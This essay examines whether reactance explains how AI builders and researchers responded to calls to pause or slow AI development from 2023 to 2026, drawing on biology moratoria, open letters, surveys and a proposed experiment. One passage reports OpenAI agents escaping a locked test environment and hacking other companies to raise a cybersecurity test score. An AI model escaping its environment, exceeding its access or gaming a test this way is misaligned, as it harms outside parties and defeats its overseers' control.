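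So the researchers faced a serious threat that had not become a restriction, and Laurin's experiments would lead us to expect reactance in that situation. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) surveyed 162 of them in 2006, and 82 replied. About 10% said the controversy had made them more committed to finishing and publicising their research. One said, "If I am attacked by these people, it's an honor". But 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and another 7% had changed their studies to make them less sensitive. Four people had changed jobs or careers or left the country. Even the researchers who became more determined because of the attack censored themselves in some way.

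The most common response was to continue the same research but describe it differently. About half the researchers removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from later grant applications, and most of them regarded the change as cosmetic. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". A count of public protests would have missed this response. The researchers could have been restoring their freedom by continuing work that politicians had tried to stop, but they could equally have been taking a sensible step to protect their grants, and Kempner did not measure reactance.

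An AI company could respond to a pause in the same way, by describing its next large training run as safety research. But it might have less reason to hide than the NIH researchers, who depended on public money. Some of them said only federal grants could pay for studies as large as theirs. A company with private investors can argue with legislators with less risk to its funding. Its employees are in a weaker position because they depend on the company for their income.

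### Threats between states

A worldwide pause might require governments to threaten one another with sanctions or worse, and such threats often fail. The political scientists Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman argue in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2023) that reactance is part of the reason. In their account, leaders may refuse a demand even when refusing will hurt them more than complying, because complying would mean letting another state decide for them.

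Reputation could produce the same refusal, because a government that gives in may look weak and invite further demands. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) use "provocation" for cases in which a threat seems to make a state more determined, and they explain it by honour and reputation. They also consider whether some cases only look like provocation, since states tend to threaten opponents who are already determined and might have resisted anyway.

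An audience should matter more if the motive is reputation. If one government privately asked another to halt a large AI project and promised never to mention it, leaders who worry only about looking weak should find this easier to accept than a public ultimatum, while leaders who resent being told what to do may dislike both. The same applies to a chief executive who receives a demand from a rival company. In either case, a private request would do less harm than a public one.

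### Two requests to biologists

Biologists have twice faced requests that resemble a call to pause AI. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

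The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. After heated arguments, they agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, and that a few experiments were too dangerous to do.

The 2014 request met organised opposition. It came that July from scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at American government laboratories. They wanted researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens, such as influenza viruses that spread more easily between mammals, until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits. Within weeks, other researchers formed Scientists for Science, which argued that research on dangerous pathogens could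 be done safely and was essential for fighting disease. In October the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The funding pause lasted until December 2017.

Reactance could explain why the two groups responded so differently. Berg and several other signatories worked with recombinant DNA, so they were proposing a limit on their own research. The Cambridge Working Group included many people who did not do the experiments they wanted to limit, and virologists may have felt that outsiders were taking decisions away from them.

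The size of the request is at least as good an explanation. In 1974 most molecular biologists could continue nearly all their work, and the letter proposed a meeting for early the following year. In 2014 a few laboratories would have had to give up a main line of research, with no date for resuming it. The virologists also disagreed with their critics about the facts. They thought the experiments could help identify dangerous strains in nature, while the critics thought scientists could learn as much from safer methods.

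Biologists in 1974 may also have complied to keep control of their field, giving up a small freedom for a few months to protect a larger one. Kempner and colleagues observe that a moratorium can reassure the public that scientists deserve their independence, and that part of its purpose is therefore "staving off additional external regulation". AI builders might accept a voluntary pause for the same reason, but only if they thought the alternative was a stricter law.

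Some of the virologists who objected in 2014 had taken part in an earlier pause. In January 2012 a group of influenza researchers, including Ron Fouchier of the Netherlands, announced a 60-day pause in their work on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. Fouchier, who later joined Scientists for Science, accepted a pause that he helped to declare and opposed one that other people demanded, as reactance theory would predict. But the 60-day pause had lasted about a year, so he also had a practical reason to distrust the next request. The researchers had also announced the 2012 pause amid intense public controversy, so it was less voluntary than it looks.

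Nobody measured reactance in any of these cases, and two or three episodes can't separate the explanations. But they are a reason not to rely too heavily on the certainty of a restriction. Biologists followed the 1974 letter even though they could have ignored it, while virologists kept objecting after the government paused funding. Who asks, how much they ask for and when the restriction ends may matter more to AI builders than whether it is already law. A demand to stop training the largest models resembles the 2014 request more than the 1974 one in two ways. It would halt some companies' main line of work, and it often comes from people who would not have to stop anything themselves.

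## How have AI builders responded to calls to stop or slow down?

In 2023, AI laboratories largely ignored a prominent call to pause their work. Three years later, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a request for tools that could slow it down. These responses don't show that builders reject harsh demands and accept mild ones, because much else differed. By 2026, AI was far more capable, and one company's AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. The 2026 request also came from builders themselves and asked for much less.

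The table compares these two calls with a third, from October 2025.

| | March 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key phrase | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" |
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it | Develop tools that could later slow AI development |
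| Addressed to | AI laboratories, then governments if laboratories did not act | Nobody in particular | The US government |
| Authors | Future of Life Institute staff, with advice from AI experts and heads of non-profits | Future of Life Institute | AI company employees, with help from OpenAI on the wording |
| Response from AI builders | Laboratories carried on, and some researchers argued against it | Unclear | More than 1,100 signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

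### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The word "must" appears in it four times. Only one instructs developers, who "must work with policymakers" on regulation. Another denies them the final say, because decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The letter also called for governments to impose a pause if laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Such demands might provoke reactance in developers.

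"At least 6 months" also left room for an extension. Nine days after the date on the letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the coordination it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A builder could reasonably have expected more restrictions, and that kind of expectation produced the boomerang effect in Sensenig and Brehm's experiment.

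The institute tried to reassure builders that the pause would affect "a very small pool of actors" and leave existing products alone. It also said it thought the companies would welcome a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors continued.

Some builders agreed with the letter. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, including Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion. The institute's list of prominent signatories also includes three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*, the pause was "largely ignored".

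The laboratories would have kept training models even if nobody had written the letter, so ignoring it is not evidence of reactance. Restoration would require a laboratory to train a model sooner, or a larger one, because it was asked not to.

Two months later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Neither man is on the institute's list of prominent signatories to the March letter.

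The May statement explicitly mentioned extinction but did not ask anyone to stop anything. Because so little time had passed, this is a fairer comparison than one between 2023 and 2026, and it suggests that something other than a frightening description of AI kept these executives from supporting a pause. They may have felt reactance to the demand, but a pause would also have cost their companies money.

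### Why people signed the letter

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, mostly the first hundred signatories with public addresses and others connected to MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. The signatories mainly wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention to how fast AI was moving.

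A few people thought the letter could help builders. Peter Reiner, a professor who studies the ethics of neuroscience, said it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". An executive who already wanted to delay a model could point to the letter without looking timid, even if the same demand threatened another builder's freedom. But Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance to build the first AI of human-level generality would let researchers or ethicists get in the way.

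These interviews provide no direct evidence about builders who refused to sign, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was small and biased. But the interviews are a reason not to treat a signature as full agreement, including a signature on the 2026 statement.

### Researchers who disowned the letter

The institute supported its claims with published research, and some of the researchers objected. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written the well-known "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models. In a joint statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic images and text so people can recognise them. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these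 recommendations.

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter's account of AI benefited the institute's supporters. Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the institute had cited, thought it was "pretty rich" for Elon Musk to sign a letter that warned about propaganda, given the reported rise in misinformation on Twitter since he bought it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was also cited, stood by the letter.

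A reactance questionnaire would detect the critics' anger and negative thoughts. But the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* also calls for regulation, aimed at transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. These critics were angry at the pause letter's reasons and priorities, and were not defending a freedom to train larger models.

### The case against a pause

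Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, explained their objections to the proposed pause in an online talk on 7 April 2023, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*.

LeCun said the call for a delay looked to him like "a new wave of obscurantism", meaning an attempt to keep people from knowledge. He compared it to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he blamed for the empire's later intellectual decline. He argued that governments could regulate products that reach the public, but not research and development. He also thought it was too early to plan safety measures for human-level AI, and said that doing so would be like trying to design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist.

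Ng's objections were more practical. He argued that models better than GPT-4 would help people in education and healthcare, and that a pause would delay those benefits. He thought laboratories were competing too hard to stop voluntarily, and said a law forcing them to stop would be "really terrible innovation policy". If human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away, he added, six months would make little difference. He also rejected the comparison with the biologists' conference at Asilomar. He said a virus could realistically escape from a laboratory, but an AI clever enough to outwit billions of people was implausible for decades.

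Of these objections, LeCun's defence of research sounds most like reactance. It resembles the view of many scientists whom Kempner interviewed. But LeCun was willing to regulate products that endangered the public, and he thought a product should be stopped if a small trial revealed real harm. He also described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development, not research. By his own distinction, a pause on GPT-4's successors would mostly have limited products, so he had less reason to oppose the letter than he seemed to think.

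Ng would have made the same claim about timing however politely the institute had asked. By 2026, events had weakened that claim.

### A call for a ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a ban on superintelligence, which it described as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Builders can do research to meet the first condition, but the ban would stay in place until the second was met too.

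More than 71,000 people have signed the open letter. According to Axios, the first 800 or so included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the musician will.i.am. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

AI builders' response is less clear. The request for a ban was stricter than the 2023 request, so we would expect a stronger reaction if only strictness mattered. But the Axios report quotes no reply from an AI company, and it describes people worried about AI catastrophe as having lost their influence over American policymakers. Few builders could have expected a government to impose the ban, so they had little reason to argue against it. The ban would also not have affected existing chatbots, so builders had less to lose immediately than they would from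 a pause on their next model.

### A request from inside the laboratories

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow them all together.

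Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports an estimate by Andrew Trask of how many staff had signed by 28 July 2026.

| Company | Signatures | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Trask counted signatures by searching the statement's web page for each company's name, then divided by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. The results are rough. The page also printed comments with their writers' names and employers, so a search could count some people twice. LinkedIn's totals include non-researchers such as software salespeople and office managers, so the share among researchers could be much higher. The Google figure is especially uncertain because it uses an employee count of 10,219, far below Google's full workforce, even though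 some signatories listed Google rather than DeepMind as their employer.

The 90% or more of employees who did not sign the statement were not necessarily opposed to it. Some may not have seen it, or may have preferred not to sign anything in public. The differences between companies are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's chief executive had signed and the company supported the statement, which made signing safer for its staff. A junior engineer there might have felt some pressure to sign.

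Mowshowitz thinks careful wording helped attract signatures. The writers asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, and said "pace" where earlier campaigners had said "pause" or "shut down". They also left out the full scale of the danger, so people could sign without believing that AI might kill everyone.

Two of these three choices changed more than tone. Asking for preparations is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown, and leaving out extinction changes which claims a signatory has to accept. Even "pace" differs in meaning from "pause", since a company can slow its work without stopping. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy praised the letter's request rather than its tone, calling it the first such letter to seem "meaningfully reasonable" because it asked the government for something that laboratories could not do alone. The employee did not want to stop AI development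 and promised to fight a permanent pause.

Other signatories would have accepted much stronger restrictions. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be urgently needed. The statement imposed no restrictions, so builders who wanted very different ones could all sign it.

### Amodei's proposals and their critics

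On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further than the employees' statement and called for development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with governments helping where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that this did not mean halting training.

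Other builders responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes how executives responded over the next few days. Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman agreed that AI should advance more slowly than it could, though he too said this did not mean stopping.

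Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed, writing that each laboratory had the responsibility, incentive and ability to make its own models safe. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most large models run on, said that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

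Some critics focused on Amodei himself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, replied that companies did not need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) on the conservative website Townhall. One company can slow down without permission, but Amodei was asking for a joint slowdown, and he thought some forms of coordination between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

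In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and allow embedded evaluators. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

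Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. He argued that large laboratories could afford the fixed costs of complying, while small companies that each adapt many models for particular customers could not. His point about costs would be much weaker if the law exempted those small companies, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and alter.

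Support for slowing down may also be weaker than it sounds. Amodei still describes pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", so even he would not accept the 2023 request. In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen observed that there were no new laws and no real enforcement. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of publicly asking for rules while paying lobbyists to oppose them. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. But some builders have acted on their words. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, although no law required it to.

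### Sorting the objections

Most of the objections from 2023 and 2026 fall into four groups. Some objectors, including Sacks and Karpf, are not AI builders, but builders can use the same arguments.

| Objection | In 2023 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It takes away a freedom | LeCun: governments should not regulate research | Zuckerberg: each laboratory should set its own pace |
| The source is suspect | Mitchell: the letter benefits the institute's supporters | Sacks: large companies want rules that small ones can't afford |
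| It would fail | Ng: competing laboratories won't stop, and six months is too short | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: China won't pause |
| The risk is overstated | Ng: AI that outwits humanity is implausible for decades | Huang, in a weaker form: companies can have both safety and innovation without new laws |

Other objections don't fit the table. Ng argued that a pause would do harm by delaying useful products, and Mitchell complained that it was worded so vaguely that nobody could tell which models it covered.

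Claims about freedom look most like reactance, but people can defend a freedom without feeling reactance. Zuckerberg's argument raises a real political question about whether companies or governments should decide how fast AI develops. He also has a financial reason to keep that decision for Meta. Huamani, a reporter, wrote that some technology leaders were "bristling" at the idea that they could not ensure safety on their own. That impression of anger may be accurate, but nobody measured how angry Zuckerberg was or whether he felt that someone was trying to limit his choices.

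Attacking the source can also restore a threatened freedom. A builder who decides that Amodei only wants to protect Anthropic's lead can dismiss his warning. But Anthropic might profit from a slowdown that preserved its lead, so suspicion of its chief executive is reasonable even for someone with no freedom at stake. Musk faced the same suspicion in 2023. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters it was "quite hilarious" to hear that Musk was trying to slow the competition, and said Musk had not helped draft the letter.

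Several people who attacked those behind the calls to stop or slow down also wanted stricter rules. Karpf argued that regulation could change companies' incentives and objected to letting the industry police itself. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers wanted regulation too. Their support for regulation suggests that distrust of a campaign does not always come from reactance.

Whether a pause would work depends partly on what competitors do. Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. If China agreed to a pause that inspectors could verify, an engineer who had sincerely made the same argument should stop objecting. If she then gave a new reason to refuse, reactance would be a more plausible explanation, though she might have had several good reasons from the start.

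Prominent critics now seem less likely to claim that the risk is overstated. In 2023 LeCun and Ng spent much of their talk arguing that human-level AI was far away. Zuckerberg and Huang, as Huamani quotes them, instead argued that companies could manage the danger. Reactance can lead people to deny a danger, but it does not explain why they would stop denying it, while new evidence might.

### Why more builders supported slowing down in 2026

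AI systems changed a great deal between the 2023 letter and the 2026 statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. It warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without much human oversight, and called for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide. Anthropic employees signed the statement, which asked for something similar, nearly two months later. Many of them may have agreed with it before they read it, so their signatures don't show whether the wording persuaded them.

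On 21 July, a week before the statement appeared, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. This was far from the takeover that Ng had dismissed in 2023, but it was a real case of AI escaping human control. Altman said he had felt the incident "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin names the hack as one of three causes of the wider alarm, along with attempts to use AI for bioweapons research and the growing number of warnings from scientists.

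The people asking had changed too. The Future of Life Institute had wanted to restrict laboratories it did not run, whereas the employees proposed limits on their own industry, much as Berg and his fellow biologists had in 1974. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A request from insiders may have provoked less reactance, but the employees may also have persuaded colleagues because they knew more about what the newest models could do.

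The size of the request may explain builders' responses as much as anything else. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to halt work they had planned for that year. The 2026 statement asked the US government to help develop tools that someone might use later, and builders could sign it without pausing their own training runs. To separate the effect of wording from that of the request's size, campaigners would have needed to ask some builders in 2026 for an immediate six-month halt in equally gentle language, or ask others for the same tools in the language of the 2023 letter.

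AI builders themselves used some of the strongest language in 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His post supported Jacob Coxon, a departing colleague who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Amodei published an essay with "must" in its title, and the heads of rival companies agreed with him within hours. Blunt language did not prevent this agreement, although builders may tolerate it better from colleagues than from campaigners.

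Amodei has given two explanations for the failure of earlier calls. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he blamed off-putting language and extreme demands for the backlash. In September he wrote that he had rejected a pause in 2023 because laboratories could not have used the time well. He compared trying to make the models of that period safe to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If that was his real reason, a politer letter would not have changed his mind. But he may have remembered his past views as more considered than they were, as people often do when they change their minds.

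## What have surveys and experiments about AI shown, and what would a direct test need?

Surveys depend less on memory than Amodei's 2026 account of what he thought in 2023, because AI researchers report their current opinions. Recent surveys suggest that most researchers accept some limits on AI but disagree about how fast to develop it. These surveys can't detect reactance, because respondents didn't see differently worded calls to stop or slow development. No published experiment appears to have tested such differences in wording on AI professionals either. An experiment with about 200 of them could detect reactance of the size seen in health research, but detecting its effect on persuasion would take several thousand.

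### Which limits do researchers accept?

In June and July 2024, 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 completed a survey that its organisers believe is the largest of AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, but only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among researchers in industry, 43% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators first. That rule would restrict work in their own field, so evidently many of these researchers don't resent every limit.

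According to Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten of the same researchers disagreed that AI developers should go as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed.

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their biggest worry, only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Misuse, misinformation and job losses were all more common answers. Just 1% worried most that progress might stall, so few were preoccupied with a pause either.

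In an earlier survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. Depending on how the question was put, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This is compatible with the 3% figure, because a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. She might read a letter about extinction, find it plausible and go back to work without feeling frightened or angry.

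Many researchers see strong reasons on both sides. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and others in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In that survey, 77% chose designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks.

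Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly about timing. The 111 participants were AI professionals and graduate students, about two thirds of them academics. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked when we should build it:

- 23% said as fast as possible;
- 28% said soon, but not as fast as possible;
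- 42% said eventually, but not soon;
- 7% said never.

In the industry group, 36% wanted AGI as fast as possible, but that group had only 18 people.

More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Four in ten in 2024 and a majority in 2026 do not establish a trend, because the surveys reached different people and wanting developers to go slower than the maximum is a much weaker position than wanting them to stop. "Slowing or stopping" also combines researchers who would like a few more months of testing with any who want a permanent ban, so a campaigner could not assume that this majority would support a particular pause.

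### What do researchers at the leading laboratories think?

Most people in these surveys would lose little if the largest laboratories stopped training new models. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, so fewer than 1,000 worked in industry or the public sector. Many of the industry researchers may use AI in other products and never train a large model.

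For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it.

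The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that automated research would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. If people denied a danger mainly to protect their work, we would expect the laboratory researchers to be more sceptical, because they have more to lose from restrictions. But they also know more about the newest models, and companies that are raising money benefit from a belief in explosive growth. The 25 people who agreed to be interviewed on this subject may not be typical of their colleagues.

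Refusals can distort larger surveys too. Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined. He objected that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. His complaint was about the survey's assumptions, and he may have felt no threat to his freedom. But if researchers who dislike talk of extinction tend to refuse such surveys, the results will leave out some of the people most likely to react against a call for a pause.

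### Are sceptics simply unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field suggests that some researchers doubt the danger because they don't know the research on it. Participants rated how well they knew several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% said they knew this term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

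People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks (r = −.23). If ignorance caused the scepticism, campaigners should explain more, and a softer tone would make little difference. But familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come first.

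People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Most participants were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

### Why can't these surveys detect reactance?

Suppose two engineers tell a surveyor that they oppose a six-month pause. One has thought for years that six months would achieve nothing. The other had no firm opinion until he read a letter telling him he must stop, which annoyed him so much that he began to argue against a pause. They give the same answer, but only the second engineer's opposition comes from reactance.

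A surveyor could ask the second engineer why he opposes the pause, but he would probably give arguments he found after he had already come to oppose it. Surveying researchers before and after a well-known open letter wouldn't reveal the cause either. If support for a pause fell, the letter might have angered people, or it might have alerted them to objections they hadn't considered. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing responses to differently worded versions of the same call.

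Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in several ways, and the share of researchers who gave it at least a 10% chance varied by 13 percentage points across the versions. Some of this difference could come from what the versions meant rather than how they were worded. In any case, asking someone to estimate a probability doesn't restrict what they can do, so the variation is not evidence of reactance.

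### Experiments on messages

The closest recent experiment on the public was about political campaigning, not AI policy. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) recruited 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The descriptions differed in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and in whether they would talk to a person or an AI chatbot.

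Respondents rated openly persuasive outreach as more threatening to people's freedom, by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom, or about half a standard deviation in each country. They also found it less acceptable and thought worse of the organisation behind it.

Their willingness to take part fell only slightly, by 0.18 points in the United States, which was not quite statistically significant, and by 0.23 in the United Kingdom. Both drops are about a tenth of a standard deviation. People can feel that someone is threatening their freedom and still be nearly as willing to listen, so an AI builder's irritation at a letter is weak evidence that the letter has lost her support.

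Using a chatbot also raised freedom threat, but by much less (0.19 and 0.27 points). In the United States, this effect was larger among people who considered AI risky. Builders who think AI is fairly safe might therefore mind an automated appeal less than other people do.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch varied the campaign's stated purpose but not how forceful the campaign was. Participants didn't read an actual argument, so the experiment couldn't show whether feeling threatened changed anyone's mind. An open letter is also an obvious attempt to persuade, so even a polite one may provoke some of this reaction.

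Field's survey included a small experiment on AI professionals. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four texts chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The texts were:

- an explanation of why AI might be hard to control, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell;
- an essay by the technologist Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other dangerous technologies;
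- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- a WIRED article on preventing the misuse of AI, which served as a baseline because it did not mention AGI or extinction.

Readers became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks, but the change was not statistically significant. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Nothing suggests that the vivid account backfired, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, an experimenter comparing two texts would usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.85 standard deviations. Asking people for their opinions beforehand helps somewhat, but a typical effect of forceful wording would still be far too small to detect.

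Participants' comments show that reactance would be hard to identify from negative thoughts alone. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that nobody should extrapolate so naively from a graph. A third thought the United States was foolish to restrict AI while enemy nations overtook it. Only the third mentions a restriction, and it is mostly about competition. Field had also invited criticism by asking what was most implausible or problematic about the text.

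The experiment compared different arguments, not commanding and polite versions of the same request, and Field did not measure whether participants felt angry or felt that their freedom was threatened. It is therefore a weak test of which arguments persuade AI professionals, and it does not test reactance.

### How to run the missing test

Suppose a university team writes a letter asking AI builders to stop training models larger than today's largest for six months. The team randomly assigns each builder to one of five groups.

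| Wording | Information about whether a pause would work | People |
|---|---|---|
| "We ask you to stop" | No | 850 |
| "We ask you to stop" | Yes | 850 |
| "You must stop. You have no alternative" | No | 850 |
| "You must stop. You have no alternative" | Yes | 850 |
| No letter | No | 850 |

All four letters make the same request and give the same description of the danger. To learn the effect of commanding wording, the team compares the 1,700 people who read a command with the 1,700 who read a polite request. The team can also use the same people to compare letters with and without information about efficacy. The letters without this information need a neutral paragraph of equal length, so that length doesn't affect the comparison.

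The efficacy paragraph has to be true. It could report that the heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, and describe a plan for checking that companies had stopped. The team should then ask builders how likely a pause is to work. If the paragraph didn't make them more confident, the team would learn little about efficacy, whether or not the builders' reactance changed.

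One group of builders receives no letter so that the experiment can detect a boomerang effect. If support for the pause is lower among builders who read a command than in this group, the command backfired. Because most builders have already heard several calls to stop or slow, the experiment measures only the effect of an additional letter. If the 2023 letter permanently hardened some people's opposition, all five groups would include such people, and the experiment wouldn't reveal that earlier effect.

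After reading, builders would complete the usual measures of freedom threat and reactance. For the list of thoughts, a neutral instruction such as "write down whatever went through your mind" would avoid the problem with Field's question.

### Measuring what builders do

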